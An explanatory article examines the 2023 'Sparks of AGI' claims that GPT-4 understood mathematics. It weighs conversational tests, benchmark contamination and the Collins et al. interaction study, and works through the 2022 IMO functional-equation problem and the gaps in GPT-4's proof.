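# The "Sparks of AGI" debate: did GPT-4 understand mathematics or imitate it?

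## What was claimed about GPT-4 and mathematics in 2023

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. Later that month, a Microsoft Research paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), started a dispute by arguing that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. The paper's main evidence included the model's work in mathematics. Critics replied that GPT-4 was only imitating competent mathematics by reproducing or recombining patterns from its training data. The dispute has continued since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its ChatGPT service in 2025 and from its programming interface in October 2026.

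### How a language model produces a solution

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". In training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that followed, then adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text, without programming in the rules of algebra.

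To answer a question, the finished model takes the question as its starting text, selects a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. If someone asks for the value of 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, the model may answer "588" immediately, so the network has to do the whole calculation before the first digit appears. Or it may first write "3 × 7 = 21", then "21 × 27 = 567", then the total. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the last step is only to add 21 and 567.

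In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), recorded the month GPT-4 was released, the paper's lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, said that the model's arithmetic improved when he asked it to print every step. But any mistake it printed became part of its input, and it would go on to produce text justifying the mistake. Bubeck called this, together with the model's inability to plan ahead, a very serious limitation for mathematics.

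After the prediction stage, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, rewarding the kinds of answer that people preferred, but this seems to have mattered little for exam performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly to next-token training, and the versions before and after fine-tuning did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. So whatever GPT-4 could do in mathematics came largely from learning to continue text. Later systems differ on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes large gains in mathematics to "reasoning systems", which came after GPT-4 and are trained to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

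### Benchmarks, contamination and formal proof

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on several mathematical benchmarks, as well as school and university exams, and compared its results with those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's percentile among human candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math (US university admission) | 700 / 800 | 590 / 800 | about 89th |
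| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 4 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AMC 12 (school competition) | 60 / 150 | 30 / 150 | 45th to 66th |
| AMC 10 (the same, for younger pupils) | 30 / 150 | 36 / 150 | 6th to 12th |
| GSM-8K (grade-school problems) | 92% | 57.1% | not given |

The results are uneven. GPT-4 did well on the admission test and about as well as a middling candidate in the AMC 12, yet on the competition for younger pupils it scored below the model it replaced. (OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentiles for the two competitions and warned that they were very uncertain.)

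OpenAI included part of GSM-8K's practice set in GPT-4's training data. The 92% score came from separate questions, but they closely resembled the ones used in training. Researchers call it contamination when the test questions themselves, or their answers, appear in the training data. A contaminated score may measure only recall. OpenAI checked the exams for contamination and found that a minority of the problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results. Outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI published no details of how it had assembled the data.

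Bubeck saw this as a reason to give up on standard benchmarks. He pointed to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests whose makers had planted a code in the files to tell whether a model had trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. His team instead probed the model in conversation, asking it new questions, follow-ups and variations and judging its replies.

Judging a reply is harder when the reply is a proof. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave routine steps for readers to fill in. A formal proof leaves nothing out. Its author writes the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. This check shows whether the proof is correct, but people may still be unable to follow it. Bubeck raised this worry in 2023, when he imagined a later model proving the Riemann hypothesis,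 then a famous open problem, in Lean, using concepts that no human could understand.

### The claim and the people who made it

Bubeck led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, and his co-authors included Peter Lee, who ran the company's research. According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they worked for six months with an unrestricted version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had fine-tuned it for release, while fitting the model into Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

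Their employer, Microsoft, also had a financial stake, having invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Bubeck has since moved to OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Sébastien Bubeck*. Commercial ties do not make the team's observations false, but outsiders could not repeat them, which was a larger problem. The team had tested an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. A reader who failed to reproduce a result could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the model had changed.

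"Sparks of AGI" made the main claim, that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do anything a human mind can do, but the authors meant something weaker. In a passage that The Decoder quoted at the time, they wrote that they were not claiming GPT-4 was perfect, was close to doing everything a person can do, or had motives and goals of its own. In the podcast, Bubeck accepted the label "lowercase" AGI and said GPT-4 lacked memory from one session to the next and the ability to learn new concepts easily.

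Even so, the wording drew criticism within weeks. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, told Wired that the paper made "some really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out to the New York Times that the authors themselves had called their approach subjective and informal.

### Why mathematics carried so much weight

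The team also tested GPT-4 on law, medicine, poetry and drawing. Much of that work is harder to grade than arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. Bubeck gave the example of a film review. If the model's review looks nothing like the ones in the test set, it may be worse or better than they are.

A single wrong step invalidates a proof. One of the first things the "Sparks of AGI" team asked GPT-4 for was a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. The standard argument, which goes back to Euclid, multiplies together all the primes in any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the list must be missing at least one prime. A careless writer might say instead that the new number must itself be prime. That version reads just as smoothly,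 but it is invalid, because the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

People also take mathematical ability as a sign of intelligence. *Sparks of AGI* used a 1994 definition of intelligence that includes reasoning, solving problems and thinking abstractly, and it treated mathematics and programming as the clearest cases of abstract reasoning. Mathematics also appealed to anyone defending a system that knows the world only through text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report the objection that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. That objection is weaker for prime numbers, because people can't feel them either.

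Euclid's proof also shows a weakness in this evidence. The proof is in a great many textbooks, so GPT-4 might have written a correct version because it understood why the argument works, or it might have put a familiar text into verse.

### Skill, intelligence and understanding

People arguing over the paper often treated three separate questions as one: whether GPT-4 was good at mathematics, whether it was generally intelligent, and whether it understood the mathematics it wrote.

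Tests can measure GPT-4's performance in mathematics, provided the test problems were not in its training data. In 2023, that performance was mixed. Bubeck said the model could solve olympiad-level problems and also make elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers.

General intelligence requires breadth, and mathematical ability is only one part of it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the verdict of Bubeck's team with those of Geoffrey Hinton, who regards today's language models as intelligent, and Yann LeCun, who has said that current systems are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen explains that they use the word "intelligence" for different things, such as performance in one case and reasoning in another.

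One system can perform better than another without understanding the subject better. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations. The other computes it from the law *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. Because the law ignores air resistance, the table scores higher on the test, with 83% correct against 76%. People can accept these scores and still disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Anyone who equates understanding with good performance must choose the table, while anyone who treats performance only as evidence of understanding can choose the equation, because it represents how distance depends on time.

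We focus here on the last question, whether GPT-4 understood the mathematics it wrote. The scores and the verdicts on AGI matter only where they bear on it.

People on both sides of the dispute often did not say what they meant by understanding. Bubeck said in a podcast that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn", after it had written code that drew one. He remarked that intelligence is very hard to define, and instead offered signs by which he recognised it, such as the ability to explain an answer and hold a discussion. Among the sceptics, arguments often relied on a missing "semantics" or a missing "world model". Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) complain in *Understanding Understanding* that these concepts are ill-defined, and that the whole discussion "has lacked a clear definition of understanding".

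Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose that a system understands a subject if its average score over all the questions in that subject is high, say 0.7 out of 1, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, say less than once in a thousand questions. By this standard, GPT-4's blunders in simple addition count heavily against it, however many olympiad problems it solves. They concluded that the language models of 2024 did not understand any sizeable subject. That kind of verdict can at least be checked, but a big enough look-up table would pass their test, and anyone who sided with the equation in the falling-object example will reject the definition for that reason.

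Researchers were already divided over whether language models could understand language before GPT-4 was released. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% said yes and 49% said no, but each respondent had to decide what that phrase meant. Nguyen thinks such debates often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement about the facts. The two sides in the argument over GPT-4 rarely stated these assumptions, though much of their dispute depends on them.

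## The case that GPT-4 understood some mathematics

In his March 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, Sébastien Bubeck said that his team's first tests of GPT-4 included mathematical questions and puzzles. The answers settled nothing, because the model might have seen something similar on the internet and matched the pattern. He became convinced only after trying a task that he was fairly sure nobody had put online. His case, pieced together from that interview and from what he and his co-authors said later in 2023, has four steps:

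1. A benchmark cannot separate memory from ability if the model may have trained on its questions.
2. New questions, followed up in conversation, can separate them.
3. GPT-4 answered new questions, explained its answers and coped when the questioner changed the task.
4. So GPT-4 had something more than stored answers.

That conclusion is modest. Bubeck went further and said that GPT-4 really understood things, which takes an extra assumption about what understanding is.

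The idea of testing a machine this way is much older than GPT-4. Alan Turing (1950) noted that people already use oral examinations to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined one for a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine might get a sonnet from a recording, but these replies depend on the examiner's questions. Turing doubted that even a firm sceptic would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance".

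### New questions instead of fixed tests

Besides contamination, Bubeck objected that existing tests were designed for people. GPT-4 passed a website's mock interviews for software engineers and outscored every human user on the Amazon one, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate can remember the previous day, because nearly everybody can, but GPT-4 could not. Similarly, a mathematics examiner who sees a correct integral assumes that the candidate can add, but GPT-4 could not be relied on to add correctly.

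All this is a reason to ask new questions, but not yet a reason to ask them in conversation. Researchers could write a new exam, keep it off the internet and mark every model's answers by the same scheme. That would deal with contamination and let other researchers repeat the test.

Bubeck did not know exactly what was in GPT-4's training data, so he could not be certain that his questions were new to it. The best he could do was to search for them and to pick tasks too odd for anyone to have bothered with. One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. He described the results on the radio programme This American Life, in the episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*. The older ChatGPT suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs out three by three on the book and resting the laptop on them.

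It is very unlikely that anyone had written down an answer to that question. Written answers to ordinary mathematical questions are more likely to exist, because people have been publishing problems and solutions for centuries. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University, said in Eisenstein's 2023 *Nature* feature, *A test of artificial intelligence*, that testers need questions that "look unlike anything on the Internet". Even then, he advised some skepticism about the results.

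### The rhyming proof

By this standard, one of the team's first requests was a poor choice. The team asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, "with every line that rhymes" (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). Bubeck later told a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the poem left him wondering "What is going on?" (Khaleej Times).

The poem is some evidence of understanding, because GPT-4 probably could not have copied it line by line from a textbook. Every line had to rhyme, so the model had to reword the proof while keeping the steps in order. A system that stored only strings of words would probably have failed to keep the argument intact. But the proof is so common in textbooks that only the verse was new, and GPT-4 could have produced that by rewording the proof without understanding why it works.

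A person's explanation of a proof can also leave it unclear whether they understand it. Timnovate's *AI try this one on* (2023), a blog post, includes a rhyming version by ChatGPT of the proof that there are infinitely many primes. ChatGPT gets the logic right. The new number has no prime factors, yet every number has a prime that divides it, so the finite list "needs eviction". The blogger then explains that the new number "will be prime", which follows only under the assumption that the list is complete, and the proof goes on to refute that assumption. The blogger may know this, but to find out, someone would have to ask them whether 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is prime. It is not, because it equals 59 × 509.

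Even that question is too familiar to a language model, because textbooks use the same example as a warning. A better one would be what happens if we add 2 to the product instead of 1. The proof then fails. For the list 2, 3, 5, the product plus 2 is 32, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list. Anyone who sees why Euclid added 1 can explain that the product is divisible by 2, so adding 2 leaves no remainder on division by 2. Eisenstein mentions that the team also asked for proofs in the style of Shakespeare, but changing the style doesn't test whether the model can answer this kind of question.

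### The unicorn

Bubeck's turning point came one night when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a coding language that mathematicians use to make figures for their papers. The model worked only with text, yet its code produced a recognisable animal, with an oval for the body, rectangles for the legs and a small yellow triangle for the horn. Bubeck reasoned that nobody would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language, so GPT-4 had nothing to copy. He said further experiments confirmed this.

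His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn anyway. According to This American Life, the team deleted the code for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They then gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn, which it put on the head.

Putting the horn back is a small geometry problem, because TikZ code places shapes by their coordinates. Suppose the original code has the centre of the head at (2, 3) and the tip of the horn at (2, 5). After the team flips the drawing, the head is at (−2, 3). A model that had only memorised the original would put the horn back at (2, 5), in the air above the tail. To place the horn correctly, the model has to work out which shape is the head and calculate the horn's position from the head's coordinates.

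Bubeck could check the drawing, which was written in a notation that mathematicians use and was much less likely than Euclid's proof to be in the training data. He also contrasted GPT-4 with earlier neural networks, which could label photographs of cats and dogs but could give a completely different label after a tiny change to the image. Researchers took this as a sign that those networks had never acquired the concept of a cat. To Bubeck, GPT-4 seemed to have the concept of a unicorn, as a body with certain parts in certain places. If training on text could produce that concept, it might also produce the concept of a prime number.

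Bubeck told Eisenstein that the horn test was "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems", but that claim is too strong. The test counts heavily against the idea that GPT-4 had memorized a finished unicorn drawing. However, GPT-4 may have trained on a great deal of drawing code, perhaps including code for horses, and learned general habits for editing it. Some people would call such habits a modest understanding of drawings, though not of mathematics.

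It is a big step from there to mathematics. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, point out that mathematical concepts have precise definitions, unlike everyday ones such as "chair", and that mathematicians can also give examples and counterexamples of a concept and relate it to others. A crude drawing of a unicorn is still a drawing of a unicorn, but a number can't be roughly prime. For example, 91 looks prime to many people but isn't, because it equals 7 × 13.

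In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck gave another example that was closer to mathematics. His group had trained two small neural networks to solve systems of linear equations, one on equations alone and the other on the same equations plus the text of Wikipedia, which ought to have been a distraction. When the training systems had three variables, both networks could solve new systems of that size, but only the one that had also seen Wikipedia could solve systems with four or five. Bubeck thought the varied data had forced that network to find more general principles, and he suspected that the same thing had happened to GPT-4 on a vast scale. He called this a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check. The experiment makes it more plausible that a text-trained model could learn a method instead of a set of answers, but it can't show which of these GPT-4 had learned for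 any given piece of mathematics.

### What follow-up questions can show

Bubeck remarked that nobody calls search engines intelligent, even though they answer hard questions too. He thought GPT-4 was different because a person could question it about its answers, and he called this interaction "of the essence of intelligence".

Conversation has one clear advantage over a written test because the questioner chooses each question after seeing the last answer. If there are 100 sensible things to ask at each turn, there are ten billion possible five-question conversations, too many for anyone to have stored a reply for each.

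Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the team, expected GPT-4 to fail because he thought language models were bluffing. He told This American Life about the time he and his wife, a psychologist, met a mathematics professor who began to describe his research. She replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models were doing the same thing, and that a better model would only keep up the bluff a little longer. After days of advanced mathematical conversation with GPT-4, he felt he was "running out of ammo" and gave up the idea. His change of mind carries some weight because he had been trying to expose a bluff. But he gave no examples of what he had asked, so listeners couldn't judge for themselves how well GPT-4 had done.

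*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) includes full transcripts. In one case study, Wenda Li of the University of Cambridge asked GPT-4 to prove that a random quantity falls *k* or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/*k*², for every *k* > 0. This is a standard result, Chebyshev's inequality. GPT-4 started by naming the inequality and restating it with different letters, which a student could do from memory.

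Li then asked whether the proof still worked when *k* was 2, √2, √2 − 1, √2 − 2 or (√2 − 2)². The proof covers all of these except √2 − 2, which is negative (about −0.59) but becomes positive (about 0.34) when squared. Li found GPT-4's answers correct, including its rejection of the negative value. He concluded that in "a couple of simple cases" the model understood assumptions and the substitution of values "beyond mere memorisation".

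This is better evidence than the poem or the unicorn because the questions were mathematical and almost certainly new, and the right answers depended on a condition in the theorem. But the questions were also easy, because the problem stated the condition *k* > 0 and GPT-4 could answer correctly by working out whether each number was positive.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had a more mixed experience in the same study. When he asked for a mathematical object with certain properties, GPT-4 tended to announce an example first and justify it afterwards, often with glaring errors. Mathematicians usually narrow down what an example could look like until they find one, but they present the example first when they write it up. Gowers thought that GPT-4 had picked up this order from their writing. He took this as support for the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a critics'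 term for systems that string likely words together without understanding them.

Gowers also found answers that were hard to explain that way. GPT-4 was very competent at differentiating functions, which suggested at least some ability to generalise. It was much worse at arithmetic, and Gowers suggested this may be because its training data contained far more step-by-step worked examples of differentiation than of arithmetic. If he was right, GPT-4 could learn a method from examples, but only when it had many of them.

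### How the questioner can help

A questioner who knows the answer can unintentionally give it away. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that people who prompt a model repeatedly risk the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when tiny movements by the people watching him showed that he had reached the right number. In a text conversation, the cue can be as slight as "Are you sure?" If the questioner asks this only after wrong answers, a model that always changes its answer when challenged will appear to notice its own mistakes. GPT-4 tended to back down. In one case study by Collins and colleagues, it began to apologise when the questioner asked how certain it was, although its answer had been right.

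Hints are a more obvious form of help. William Hart, another mathematician in the study, asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯))).

When GPT-4 got stuck, Hart suggested removing the square roots one at a time, starting from the value 3. The square of 3 is 9, which is 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root must equal 4. The square of 4 is 16, which is 1 + 3 × 5, so the root after that must equal 5, and a pattern appears. GPT-4 readily took up the suggestion but made algebra mistakes every time. Even if it had succeeded, the main idea would have been Hart's.

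Help from the questioner can't explain everything, though. Gowers asked GPT-4 to describe a strategy before giving an example, and also posed as a student asking for hints. The answers improved a little, but not enough to change his general conclusions. Li's question about the five values of *k* gave no clue about which one was the exception.

The questioner also chooses which conversations to publish, and readers who see only the successes can't tell how many attempts failed. Collins and colleagues addressed this in a separate part of their study by releasing all 261 rated interactions. Participants ranging from undergraduates to professors tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with the help of three models, and rated every reply for correctness and helpfulness without knowing which model they were using. They preferred GPT-4 most often. But some participants who had doubted that they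 could solve a problem themselves gave a wrong answer full marks for correctness, so the value of a conversation as a test depends on the person conducting it.

Even experts may give too much credit to a program that can hold a conversation. In the 1960s a simple program called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking up keywords and asking open-ended questions, and some users talked to it as though it were human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that this "ELIZA effect" helps to explain the enthusiasm for ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein, when discussing Turing's test, that chatting to a program and forming impressions is "clearly not a robust way to evaluate it". The objection is weaker in mathematics if the questioner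 checks the replies, because a friendly tone may make a proof more persuasive but can't correct a false step.

### The standard behind the argument

Bubeck's tests imply that a system understands a subject, roughly, if it can answer questions it has not seen before, explain its answers and adjust them when the question changes, though he did not define understanding himself. Khaleej Times quotes the team's own phrase, "deep and flexible understanding".

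We judge people in much the same way. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions changes the numbers, asks for a reason and perhaps tries a problem in a different form. The standard allows mistakes, since a pupil who passes may still make some the next day. Bubeck accepted this, saying that intelligence has nothing to do with being universal or optimal, because people are neither.

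Others give failures much more weight. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would not say that a system "understands" if it gives ridiculous answers more than very rarely. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that she was not sure she could call it "knowing" or "understanding" if a system does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. More transcripts would not settle this, because both sides could accept them all and still disagree about how many bizarre answers are too many.

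A deeper disagreement is about whether performance is enough to show understanding. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, distinguishes "principled reasoning" from faking it, by which he means giving correct answers from memory and pattern finding. For him, it matters how a system reaches its answer, and a good answer is at most a clue to that. By Bubeck's standard, a system whose answers and explanations held up under any questioning would count as understanding the subject, however it produced them.

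Not all of Bubeck's co-authors went as far as he did. Peter Lee had been startled by an early demonstration in which GPT-4 answered a biology question and correctly explained its answer, but he told This American Life that he was not willing to say it truly understood. Eldan called GPT-4 "an intellectual being", then added that perhaps he did not want to call it intelligent, only capable of what an intelligent person can accomplish.

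Bubeck thought that proving a new theorem would be the clearest demonstration of understanding, but said that GPT-4 could not do it. Without such a proof, he wanted a hard mathematical problem that the model was unlikely to have seen, and the team offered one at the level of a mathematical olympiad.

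## The olympiad problem in the paper, worked through

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, who get six problems over two days and have to write out a full proof for each. Problem 2 of the 2022 contest is about functions *f* that turn every positive real number into a positive real number. It asks for all such functions with the property that, for each *x*, exactly one *y* satisfies

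*x f*(*y*) + *y f*(*x*) ≤ 2.

The problem requires every number *x* to have exactly one partner, meaning a number *y* that satisfies this inequality with it. The partner may be *x* itself. Most functions fail. If *f*(*x*) is always 1, for example, the inequality becomes *x* + *y* ≤ 2, so 0.5 has infinitely many partners and 3 has none. The function *f*(*x*) = 1/*x* works because the left side becomes *x*/*y* + *y*/*x*, which equals 2 when *y* = *x* and is larger for every other *y*, so each number's only partner is itself.

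That answer is fairly easy to guess. The hard part is proving that no other function works.

Bubeck's team did not give GPT-4 the problem in this form. According to readers of the paper, the team used a variant with a function *g* instead of *f*. For each *x*, exactly one *y* satisfies

*g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ 2*xy*.

The only solution is *g*(*x*) = *x*².

### A proof of the variant

Take a number *x* with partner *y*, and suppose that they are different. Since *x* has only one partner, it is not its own partner, so *g*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) > 2*x*², which means *g*(*x*) > *x*². The inequality stays the same if *x* and *y* trade places, so *x* is also the only partner of *y*, and the same reasoning gives *g*(*y*) > *y*². Together, these give

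*g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) > *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy*.

The last part holds because *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy* equals (*x* − *y*)², and a square is never negative. But partners must satisfy *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ 2*xy*, which is a contradiction. Every number must therefore be its own partner, so *g*(*x*) ≤ *x*² for every *x*.

The remaining step is to show that *g*(*x*) is never smaller than *x*². Suppose *g*(3) were 8 instead of 9. Since *g*(*y*) ≤ *y*² for every *y*, any *y* with 8 + *y*² ≤ 6*y* is a partner of 3. That inequality is the same as (*y* − 3)² ≤ 1, so every number from 2 to 4 is a partner of 3, when only one is allowed. In general, if *g*(*x*) is below *x*², every positive *y* with (*y* − *x*)² ≤ *x*² − *g*(*x*) is a partner of *x*, and there are infinitely many of these however small the gap is. So *g*(*x*) = *x*² for every *x*. This function works, because *x*² + *y*² ≤ 2*xy* only when *x* =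 *y*.

The algebra is school-level. The hard part is thinking to ask whether a number is its own partner, and seeing that *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy* then finishes the argument.

### Whether the variant is easier

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, called the team's conclusion potentially "extremely misleading" because the problem had been "significantly" simplified. As far as the inequality goes, though, the two versions are equivalent. Dividing both sides of the original inequality by *xy* gives

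*f*(*x*)/*x* + *f*(*y*)/*y* ≤ 2/(*xy*).

Substituting *a* for 1/*x* and *b* for 1/*y* turns the inequality into *a f*(1/*a*) + *b f*(1/*b*) ≤ 2*ab*. If we define *g*(*a*) as *a f*(1/*a*), this is the variant. Every positive number has exactly one reciprocal, so the substitution preserves the number of partners. It also works in reverse, with *f*(*x*) = *x g*(1/*x*), which turns the solution *x*² back into 1/*x*.

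The written solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2022 IMO Problems/Problem 2* addresses the original problem directly and uses much the same argument as the proof above.

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for partners | *x f*(*y*) + *y f*(*x*) ≤ 2 | *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≤ 2*xy* |
| If *x* is not its own partner | *f*(*x*) > 1/*x* | *g*(*x*) > *x*² |
| Key inequality | *x*/*y* + *y*/*x* ≥ 2 | *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy* |
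| Solution | 1/*x* | *x*² |

Equivalent problems can differ in difficulty. In the original, each term on the left mixes *x* and *y*. In the variant, *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) are separate terms on one side and 2*xy* is on the other, which will remind anyone with olympiad training of *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy*. The rewriting therefore works as a hint, much like William Hart's suggestion to remove the square roots one at a time. Ma and colleagues had a point about the difficulty, although the variant GPT-4 was asked to prove is just as strong as the original.

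An extra assumption could have helped GPT-4 more than the change of form. Marc Sage (2022), in *Une équation fonctionnelle "optimale"*, shows how much shorter the original becomes if *f* is continuous, meaning roughly that its graph has no jumps. His argument carries over to the variant. Suppose *y* is the partner of *x* and *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) is strictly less than 2*xy*. If *g* is continuous, moving *y* slightly keeps the sum below the limit, so *x* has other partners too. That is not allowed, so partners must satisfy *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) = 2*xy*, and for all other pairs the sum is larger than 2*xy*. Pairing *x* with itself then gives *g*(*x*) ≥ *x*² for every *x*. For partners, this means

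2*xy* = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy*.

Both ends are the same, so everything in between must be equal, and *g*(*x*) = *x*².

GPT-4 had less to do than a contestant if the team's prompt stated that *g* was continuous or gave *x*² as the answer to be proved. Readers who discussed the variant quoted its inequality but mentioned neither detail.

### GPT-4's answer to the original problem

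Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original problem and printed its answer in full. It found the right function, 1/*x*, but the proof does not work. Writing *p* for the partner of *x*, the argument runs as follows:

1. The left side must be exactly 2 for partners, since otherwise *y* could be increased slightly to give *x* a second partner.
2. So *x f*(*p*) + *p f*(*x*) = 2.
3. Exchanging *x* and *p* gives *p f*(*x*) + *x f*(*p*) = 2.
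4. Therefore *x f*(*p*) = *p f*(*x*).
5. Therefore *x* = *p*, so every number is its own partner.
6. So 2*x f*(*x*) = 2, and *f*(*x*) = 1/*x*.

Ma and colleagues point out that the first step assumes that *f* is continuous, which the problem does not say. The worst mistake is in steps 3 and 4. The equation in step 3 is the one in step 2 with its two terms swapped, but GPT-4 treats it as new information and concludes that the terms are equal. By the same reasoning, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 would prove that 0.5 equals 1.5. Step 5 doesn't follow either, because if *f*(*x*) were *x*, the equation in step 4 would hold for every pair of numbers, equal or not.

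GPT-4 then checked only that *y* = *x* satisfies the condition. It didn't show that every other *y* fails, although the problem asks for exactly one such *y*. That would have required the inequality *x*/*y* + *y*/*x* ≥ 2, which is not in its answer.

This somewhat supports the charge that the rewriting mattered, since GPT-4 missed the inequality that the variant makes easier to see. But it is only one answer, and it didn't come from the early version of GPT-4 that Bubeck's team used. The failure might be due to the wording of the problem, a difference between the versions or bad luck.

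The answer also looks a lot like imitation. Exchanging two variables is a standard move in problems about unknown functions because it often produces a different equation. Here it can't, because the condition is symmetric in *x* and *y*, but GPT-4 made the move anyway and continued as though it had worked. If the problem had given continuity, the first step would have been sound, and Sage's argument could have finished the proof in a few lines.

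Later models have made similar mistakes. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, handled a problem about strictly increasing functions that take every real value and satisfy *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. The model tried functions of the form *ax* + *b*, whose graphs are straight lines, and found 5*x*. It then declared this the only solution without considering any function whose graph is not a straight line. The answer is correct, and a benchmark that checks only final answers would give it full credit, but at the olympiad the proof would earn few points or none. (OpenAI did reach a gold-medal-level score at the 2025 olympiad, as Scientific American reported.)

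### The dispute over the published proof

Bubeck's team described GPT-4's proof of the variant as correct. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader said the proof was wrong and objected to a line from the case where *g*(*x*) > *x*². GPT-4 had taken the partner *y* of *x* and stated that *g*(*y*) must be less than *y*², since otherwise *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) would exceed 2*xy*. The reader could not see why the sum would exceed 2*xy* and thought the line was nonsense.

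Other readers supplied the missing reason. If *g*(*x*) > *x*² and *g*(*y*) ≥ *y*², then *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) is greater than *x*² + *y*², which is at least 2*xy*. The first reader accepted this and changed their description of the proof from "incorrect" to "incomplete".

So the step GPT-4 left out was the key inequality. A mathematician might supply it without noticing it was missing, but this reader would not give GPT-4 the benefit of the doubt. Anyone trying to prove the claim by contradiction would want to show that *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) > 2*xy*, so a writer could give that as the reason without knowing how to prove it. The reader would have had the same suspicion about a person. Careless notation made it worse. GPT-4 had introduced a separate symbol for the partner but did not use it in this line, and another reader complained that near the end it seemed to use one letter for two different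 numbers.

Yousefzadeh and Cao (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, were harsher. They wrote a 260-line proof of the original problem in Lean and said this made it obvious that GPT-4's published proof was "incorrect and missing a crucial step". They did not say which step, and they described GPT-4's proof as a proof of the original problem, without mentioning the variant. Since Lean allows no gaps, they may have been objecting to the same missing inequality.

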